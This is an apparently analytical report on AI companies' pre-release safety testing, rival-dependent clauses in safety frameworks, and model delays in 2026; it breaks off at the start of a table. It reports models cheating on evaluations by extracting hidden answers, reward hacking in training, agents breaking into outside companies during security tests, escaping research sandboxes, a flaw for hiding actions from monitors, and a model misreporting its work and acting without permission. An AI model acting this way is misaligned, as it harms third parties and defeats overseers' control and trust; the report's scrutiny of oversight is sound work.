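METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week to three weeks, then dropped to two. METR had three weeks with o3 and o4-mini around the time the Financial Times' sources complained of having only days, so OpenAI evidently gave some testers more time than others. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and among these models only GPT-5 came close.

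METR considered even three weeks a short time to test o3 and o4-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's statement that the models would probably score higher than they did in its own test if testers put more effort into drawing out their abilities.

More time would not have solved some of METR's other problems. METR based its conclusions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on assurances from OpenAI. For example, OpenAI stated that it had not trained the model in ways that would encourage it to hide bad intentions in its written reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results. METR could not independently confirm these statements and assumed they were true.

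METR (2026) could not settle on a result for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error, if those attempts were discarded. Because the estimate depended so heavily on how METR treated cheating, another week of the same tests would not have settled which figure was right.

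METR still judged the model unlikely to be far beyond the state of the art, but it relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on confidential information. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

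Google and xAI drew complaints in 2025 for releasing models before publishing any account of the safety tests. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a model card on 16 April. Between those dates, it told TechCrunch that it used experimental releases to collect feedback, that it had already tested the model's safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Some AI policy researchers complained that the published card was too sparse to show whether Google had kept its promises. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that it was keeping them.

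Google's reporting did become fuller. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares how three developers described their chemical and biological tests, and rates the reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude 4 among the most detailed of that spring. All three reports had gaps, and each included useful details missing from the other two.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, and Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, criticised it publicly. Both worked for competitors, although their own companies did publish such reports. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the release.

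A late report does not prove that the testing was short. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, asked developers about outside testing for a comparison published in November 2025. According to its *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the longest continuous access OpenAI reported giving any tester of GPT-5 was between two and three weeks. Google reported between three and five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4. Neither Google nor xAI named its testers, and Google's own staff rated the severity of the testers' findings and wrote the report. People outside the companies can't easily check these figures.

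It is also unclear what "before release" means in Google's case. The Gemini version that Google named in connection with outside testing is dated 6 May, six weeks after the public could first try the model. A company can release a model to the public as "experimental" and still describe later work as testing before deployment.

In these two cases, Google and xAI broke with the practice of publishing safety results at launch. Results published later can't help a customer who has to choose a model on release day, or a researcher who wants to challenge the tests before people rely on the product. But neither case shows that the company spent less time testing than it had on earlier models.

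### Scoring the companies

Three projects have tried to compare companies more systematically. In one of them, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping those commitments, the first of which were made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. A company that tested carefully but published nothing would score badly. The study also covers only one period, so it can't show whether practice was getting worse.

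The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on how much they disclose about their models, including training data, risks and use. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. The fall fits the complaints about late and thin reports, but some of it comes from the researchers changing many of the questions and adding companies that had not taken part before. Like the White House study, the index measures how open companies are, not how well they test.

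The third project, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades safety practice more broadly. The institute says it wants to counteract competitive pressure by making safety practices visible and easy to compare. For the July 2026 edition, experts graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The seven reviewers used public information and the companies' survey answers, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. They gave no company an A in any area.

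eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind on the American grade scale, where 4 is an A and 0 is an F. A year earlier, their scores in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) were 2.64, 2.10 and 1.76. xAI fell from a D to an F over the same period. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta moved from sixth place to fourth between the two most recent editions of the index.

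The leading companies' scores rose slightly, whereas they should have fallen if competition were steadily wearing down safety at every company. OpenAI, which had faced the most criticism for rushed tests, came first for risk assessment in 2026. The Future of Life Institute credited OpenAI's broader set of tests and its work with a range of outside testers. OpenAI had listed nine outside organisations for GPT-5. But a grade for breadth does not measure how much time each tester had, which can be short even when a company adds testers and topics.

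Small changes in the scores mean little. The scores depend on the judgement of a few experts, and the institute that publishes them has its own views about how companies should behave. Missing answers also affect the grades. Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies in the previous edition had answered the survey. In 2026, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, and three of those four received an F. Not responding may itself be a bad sign, but it also gives reviewers less to credit. Mistral, which came last, objected that the framework did not suit its approach of releasing models that users can download and modify.

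### Testing periods in 2026

Reports of short testing periods continued in 2026. The clearest decline is in the UK AI Security Institute's access to Anthropic's models. According to the system cards that miclchen quotes, the institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025, then had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 that November and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The US government's testing centre had one week with each Opus model. Apollo Research declined to formally assess Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments it needed would have taken too long.

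OpenAI's testers had similar amounts of time. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for eight days in April, and Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. In July, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) doesn't specify how many testers complained or which companies they meant. It also reports that several testers often have to share one connection to a model with a cap on its use, so they can't run a large evaluation even in the days they get.

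In September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK institute, which had tested the previous model, Mythos 5. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that people familiar with the decision told the Financial Times it had caused concern in the British government. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and the reason for not giving it to the institute is not public, so this case is weak evidence about the effects of competition.

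Safety reports also continued to appear after release. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed a version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model dated 11 February, and published its review on 12 March, five weeks after the launch. In a separate review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR concluded that one section did not adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

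These cases don't establish an industry average, because they involve different testers doing different work and many testing periods remain secret. But they give no sign that developers responded to the criticism of 2025 by making longer tests normal, and developers' published policies do not require longer tests. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible" (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026), so a developer can shorten a test to three days without breaking any of these promises.

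### Whether competition was the cause

The evidence that competition caused the rushed testing comes mostly from people who were there. The Financial Times' sources attributed the lack of time to competitive pressure, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, said he had seen safety work rushed to meet shipping dates. Testers and engineers know when a deadline is too tight, but they are less likely to know why the company's leaders chose it. A launch date may reflect a promise to investors or impatience as well as fear of a rival. GPT-4o's launch date was the only one that the reporting tied to a particular competitor's event.

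More frequent releases may also explain the shorter testing. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o 14 months later, but between February and November 2025 it launched GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. No company could test each of those models for six months in turn. It might not need to, because a small change to a model already tested requires less new work. METR regarded GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a low-risk step beyond GPT-5, and a two-week evaluation makes more sense for such a model than for a new generation. Competition may still be the underlying cause if companies release models this often because their rivals do.

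Tests did not consistently get shorter as competition grew. METR spent its longest period testing an OpenAI model in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI faced at least as much competition as it had that February. xAI, which was trying to catch up with larger rivals, reported the longest outside test, although its claim is hard to check.

Some obstacles to safety testing would remain even if AI companies didn't compete. Larger tests would still need more computing power, and testers would still depend on a company that could just as easily limit their access or stop inviting them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on a company's "good side", and he attributed short testing periods and limited access to this dependence.

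A better test would measure whether the gap between a developer's planned and actual evaluation time grew when a rival was about to launch. Companies have these figures in their internal records but don't publish them.

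## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Developers seldom admit that a rival influenced a particular test, but OpenAI and Anthropic both state in their safety frameworks that rivals' conduct can change their own precautions. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Anthropic promises to hold back its most advanced models only if it is well ahead of its competitors or if they are careful too. These clauses affect testing because they help determine what a developer must do when a test finds something dangerous, though they don't mention the length of testing.

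### OpenAI's clause

The clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), under which the company later rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. The next rating down, "High", is for a model that significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well.

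OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it must then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

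The change may cover only the capability area concerned, so a rival's careless release of a hacking model would not justify weaker biological safeguards. OpenAI's announcement of the framework described the trigger as a rival releasing a high-risk system, but the clause also covers a system that a rival has built and kept in-house. OpenAI would find it very hard to check the safeguards on such a system. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when the framework came out.

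OpenAI's leadership decides whether the company has confirmed a rival's carelessness, although the board can reverse the decision.

When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The three conditions do not apply to that judgement. If a rival is careless, OpenAI could therefore accept modest safeguards as sufficient without announcing that it had lowered its requirements, although it does promise to publish its reasons for major releases.

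In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. A month later, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. It had earlier expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 version. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify its newer practices. No revised version of the clause seems to have appeared by early December.

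### Anthropic's old promise and its replacement

Anthropic's earlier promise did not mention rivals. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy, first released in 2023, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptably low. Anthropic would have to wait if the measures were not ready.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, disputes that this was ever an unbreakable promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving many people the impression that it had bound itself to pause even if others did not. A commenter on his post quotes an earlier description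 of such commitments, under which a company would delay a model "if needed", and says it would be odd if that had meant "unless others are not delaying".

Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) called a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic will keep its existing protections on models that could help people with basic training make known biological weapons. For more capable models, it recommends stronger measures, including security against the best-resourced governments, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

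Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets out three situations in which competitors change what the company must do. The last row of the table shows what it must do when none of them applies.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
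| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
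| A close competitor is careless, or Anthropic cannot tell | No commitment to delay |

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. The first two commitments apply only to highly capable models. Anthropic also does not say how many months make a lead "significant", and it judges for itself whether it has one.

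The rewrite removed an obligation to pause, but Anthropic may still pause when no commitment requires it. The company made this explicit in April 2026, and the current version adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

Anthropic must also justify going ahead on the grounds that its own models add little to a high risk already posed by the industry's models. In its regular public risk report, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of the directors, as well as by the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

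### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and "advance the public benefit". Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

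The second reason is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to find dangerous capabilities when it tested its models. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that such a finding could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky, quoted by Gallagher, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements because of it.

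Two weeks before the rewrite took effect, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. When a test result is that uncertain, a company that would have to stop if its model had crossed the threshold has a strong reason to conclude that it has not.

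This explanation comes from the people who made the change, so it is not neutral, but any developer whose own tests can delay its release has the same incentive to avoid finding dangerous capabilities. The new policy weakens that incentive for Anthropic, but also weakens its duty to stop when it finds such a capability.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, but without a list of conditions like OpenAI's. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

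In its Frontier AI Framework of the same month, Meta let other companies' releases affect the danger rating itself. Its highest rating was for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Read literally, that could exclude a model whose dangerous abilities were already available from a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this in some of their biological thresholds by using a fixed baseline, which a rival's new release can't change. OpenAI considers what a model adds to the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Companies revise these documents often, so Google DeepMind and Meta may have changed their wording since early 2025.

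### Two companies with the same clause

Suppose companies A and B each run a filter that blocks dangerous questions about biology but also turns away some legitimate customers. Each company's policy is to keep its filter only if the other keeps one. The numbers below are invented and show how much each outcome is worth to each company, counting sales, reputation and the risk of a disaster.

| | B keeps its filter | B drops its filter |
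|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its filter** | A 10, B 10 | A 2, B 8 |
| **A drops its filter** | A 8, B 2 | A 5, B 5 |

If A is sure that B will keep its filter, A does better by keeping its own, because 10 is more than 8. If A is sure that B will drop it, A does better by dropping its own, because 5 is more than 2. The same is true for B. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one where both companies keep their filters and one where both drop them, and both companies prefer the first.

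When A is unsure what B will do, its choice depends on *p*, the probability it gives to B keeping its filter. Keeping its own filter is worth 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) to A, and dropping it is worth 8*p* + 5(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 0.6, so A keeps its filter only if it thinks B is more than 60% likely to do the same.

Suppose that both have filters, and A hears a false report that B has switched its filter off. A isn't certain, but its estimate of *p* falls to 50%. Keeping the filter is now worth 6 to A and dropping it 6.5, so A drops it. B sees that A has dropped its filter and drops its own. By the time A learns that the report was false, B's filter is off, and restoring A's filter would lower A's payoff from 5 to 2.

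If A had discovered the mistake before B reacted, A could have restored its filter and B would have kept its own. Companies that can check each other quickly are therefore much safer with such policies than companies that rely on rumours. Even rare mistakes add up. If each company has a 2% chance every month of wrongly deciding that the other has dropped its filter, and nobody corrects a mistake in time, the chance that both filters are still in place after a year is only about 62%.

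A mistake in the other direction could bring the filters back. If A wrongly believed that B had restored its filter, A might restore its own and so persuade B to do the same. But A would need to be more than 60% confident that B had restored its filter, and it has good reason to doubt such news, since every developer wants to look careful.

OpenAI's clause has a protection that A and B lack, because it requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the careless rival. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, A scores 100, B scores 60, and both now have OpenAI's clause. Leaving the other conditions aside, A may go down to 61. B then can't use the clause to go lower, because A still scores higher. But if A wrongly believes that B scores 40, A may go down to 41, and B may then go down to 42, close to what A had believed. Such mistakes are easy to make because real safeguards can't be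 scored this way.

The two companies' clauses also have different defaults. OpenAI keeps its safeguards high unless it can confirm that a rival is careless. Anthropic has no duty to delay a highly capable model unless it has evidence that it is ahead of its rivals or that they are being careful. If two companies knew nothing about each other, both would keep their safeguards in place under OpenAI's clause, but both would be free to go ahead under Anthropic's. Developers know little about one another's safeguards, so the default probably matters more than the exact trigger.

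### Who benefits when a careful company holds back?

The argument for these clauses is strongest when the danger comes from misuse. Someone who wants help with an attack can choose among models, so one company's filter will stop fewer attackers if another company provides that help freely. The company with the filter may also lose customers to the one without it, which would leave it less money for safety research. A rival has less to gain from cutting safety measures if it expects others to match the cuts. And an unconditional promise has little effect if everyone suspects that the company will drop it under pressure.

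However, this argument can easily be overstated. An attacker may not have access to every model, and the careless company's model may be less capable. In Gan's model, restraint by one company reduced the risk, though far less than a rule that bound all three companies.

The argument is also weaker for accidents that start inside a company. If OpenAI's agents break out of a test environment, a rival's weak security does not reduce the damage. OpenAI's framework covers both misuse and models that cause harm on their own, but its clause does not distinguish between them.

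The main objection to clauses that depend on rivals is that they let the least careful company set the standard. OpenAI's policy allows it to lower its safeguards if just one rival is careless. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if *all* those that have highly capable models, or are close to having them, are careful, so one careless competitor releases Anthropic from the promise. If there were five such competitors and each independently had a 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all five were careful would be 59%. The company applying the clause also decides whether its rivals are careless, and it has a commercial interest in finding that they are.

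Gallagher, drawing on a watchdog called the Midas Project, goes further and argues that companies writing their own rules will converge on the weakest ones. She cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Anthropic's rewrite fits the prediction fairly well. But most of her other examples show companies stretching or ignoring their own rules, which is better evidence of weak enforcement than of companies copying the least careful rival.

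A legal minimum could stop companies from weakening their safety policies in response to rivals, since no company could go below it. California already requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But according to Gallagher, Anthropic wrote a separate and much thinner document to comply with that law, which left the detailed promises in its main policy without legal force. OpenAI also has a separate compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and uses its Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires. The legal minimum may therefore be well below what either company currently does.

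### Has any developer used such a clause?

No developer is publicly known to have lowered its safeguards under one of these clauses. OpenAI would have to announce such a change and is not known to have done so. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones go ahead, "has not yet arisen". A company could still have given some weight to its rivals' models in an internal judgement without outsiders knowing.

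In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its central commitment, citing what rivals would probably do. It had warned earlier that it might drop commitments if other companies did not keep similar ones. Anthropic acted on a prediction, whereas the clause in OpenAI's policy would have required OpenAI to confirm that rivals had already been careless.

Developers have also found ways around their rules that are easier than showing that a rival has been careless. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model when the company uses it internally on a large scale. According to Gallagher, OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. The framework mentions that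 ability when it describes the danger, but not in the requirement. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and said the limit did not apply to models designed for coding.

However, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company acknowledged a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI said it paused without knowing whether other developers kept comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

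## Releases delayed or restricted in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all delayed or restricted new models, and Anthropic and OpenAI also paused some of their training. Developers do, then, sometimes hold back a finished model while rivals release theirs. Each company made these decisions itself, and most of the evidence about its reasons comes from its own executives.

### Claude Mythos Preview

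Anthropic had the first of its Mythos models in February but did not make them generally available until June, according to a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). In the meantime, only a small group of cyber defence partners could use them while Anthropic built stronger safeguards against hackers. An unauthorised group gained access to Mythos the day Anthropic announced it in April, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post that is sharply critical of the company.

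Anthropic also slowed some of its other work that spring. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview in February because the model had started to find ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April, it stopped all changes to its training environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns those rewards, for about a month. It found faults in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Some of this was overdue repair work, since Anthropic had been producing training environments faster than it could check them.

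By October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's restraint gave defenders a head start of some months but could not keep the ability from others for long.

### Security tests that reached real companies

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to a letter from US Representative Casar's office, OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start checking its own records on 23 July. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar disclosures by Meta in August and Google in September.

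Anthropic had missed its earliest incident for about three months. A complaint in the letter was that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. In this case a rival's openness made Anthropic more careful, whereas Google disclosed its incidents only after the Wall Street Journal inquired.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, Kahn (2026) reported in August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources towards safety. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

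Anthropic also stopped outside organisations from running cyber evaluations on its unreleased models. It had let them resume by 31 August, so the halt probably lasted less than six weeks. The three break-ins all started in a test environment run by an outside company, where someone had left internet access on by mistake. In a separate test by UK AISI, the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online.

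Security tests are unusually risky because they run models without their normal safeguards, reward persistence in getting around obstacles, and are repeated many thousands of times. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment. Partners must now check before a test that the environment is sealed and that the task can be solved, and must monitor the model continuously during the test.

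These checks are sensible but take time, and Anthropic recommends doing some of them at length before a test begins. A tester who has a model for only a few days will have less time for the evaluation itself. Developers that want safer outside tests will therefore have to allow more time for them or accept less thorough results.

Running the old tests for longer might not have prevented the incidents either. Anthropic later wrote that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

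As the investigations continued, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, described new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems on 22 October. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

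In an interview with Fortune (2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called the summer's slowdowns a good first step. But he wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify, and he thought the companies still lacked serious controls to prevent such incidents.

### GPT-6 Astra's short restriction

OpenAI had warned about Astra's hacking ability, and when it released the model in September, it gave businesses access first so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems (Semafor, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). The restriction was much shorter than the one on Mythos. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, quoted in Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), that all paying ChatGPT users would get the model "over the coming days".

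OpenAI had good commercial reasons to keep it short. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that OpenAI had been releasing models less often than its rivals, and Anthropic was already selling Claude Fable 5.1 at the price OpenAI chose for Astra.

A delayed release does not automatically give outside testers more time. Despite the slowdown, Apollo Research still had only three days with the model. OpenAI needed the extra time to build and check its own safeguards, but it could have given outside testers more of it.

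### Meta's delay of Muse

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in mid-September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta had disclosed in August that a Muse model had hacked another company during an outside firm's security test. Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while suggesting that AI companies did not need to slow down together, so he had a reason to present Meta as careful. Meta does not seem to have said how long the delay lasted or what it tested in that time, which makes this the weakest of the year's cases.

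### OpenAI's 11-day pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's claim that it found no easy route to the internet that an agent could hide from the company's monitors. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

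OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company's researchers raised concerns after internal tests. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest with users than the earlier Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone than the earlier model to going ahead without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

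Reports differ on whether this was a delay. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, says OpenAI postponed the release, while Zeff writes that OpenAI was scrapping it and would work on making later, more capable models safer. Either way, OpenAI ran tests, disliked the results and gave up a planned launch. This was the clearest evidence that year that a developer's own testing can stop a release.

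### Anthropic's two delays in November

On 30 November Amodei announced two delays at Anthropic. The company had moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* explains. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and it gave no end date for that pause. Some news reports treated the two delays as one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a release delayed by six weeks, but the six weeks apply to training.

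Amodei said no incident had caused the training delay. Anthropic is using the time to align the model better and make it harder to steal. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the company is moving well over 100 technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, has already moved dozens of them, and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems. Smaller research projects continue. Amodei said the delay could last longer if he was not satisfied by January.

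Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see when training begins. The delay was also not entirely new. Anthropic's prospectus, from its 26 October application to sell shares to the public, already said that it had delayed a training run by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that the delay was real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the prospectus listed the delay as a business risk, and it was presented to the public five weeks later as an act of leadership.

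Outsiders could better check such claims if an evaluator with continuing access inside the company could see the training schedule and publish what changed.

### Why they waited

OpenAI's actions in September are hard to explain without real concern about safety. Its 11-day pause uncovered flaws that needed fixing, and a company trying to advertise its technology would be unlikely to announce that its newest model was less honest than the last one. Anthropic's early caution about Mythos also looks reasonable in hindsight, because a later Mythos model attacked real systems when testers ran it without safeguards.

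Caution protects companies from lawsuits. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that people could sue over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The victims and culprit of the summer's break-ins can be identified, which makes it easier to sue over them than over most harms from AI. Anthropic also warned that a serious accident at any developer could bring a public backlash and new regulation for the whole industry, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. That gives each company a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but a weaker reason to be careful when its rivals are not.

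Government pressure grew over the year. OpenAI announced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and members of Congress had been pressing Anthropic about its incidents. This pressure may have affected how the companies timed and described their later delays. It explains the restrictions on Mythos less well, because they began months before the July incidents became public.

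Restricted access can have commercial value too. A model that only selected partners may use sounds powerful, and a company can strengthen its ties with those partners before it sells to everyone. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came around the time of product launches or fundraising, but says it can't prove that anyone planned this. Restricting Astra also served customers by giving businesses time to repair their systems.

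A shortage of computing power might reduce what a developer loses by waiting. A developer without enough chips to serve everyone who wants a new model loses less by limiting access, and if it postpones a large training run, it can use the chips for paying customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi writes that Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing and will need more. That fits the explanation, but it is not evidence that a shortage caused any of the delays.

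Employees also influence how companies handle safety. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, claims that the company's responsible practices help it hire, and that other companies take an interest in a practice after a few recruits turn them down for lacking it. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers.

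These motives are hard to separate because they usually favor the same decision. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that the decisions Amodei lists as sacrifices were costly, but believes that other legitimate considerations forced several of them. If so, a company might not make the same choice when safety is the only reason for it.

### What waiting cost

Rivals kept releasing models while Anthropic and OpenAI waited. The table leaves out the summer training pauses and Meta's delay. Its last two rows rely partly on a list of Google's releases in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is not a strong source.

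| What the company held back | How long | Models rivals released meanwhile |
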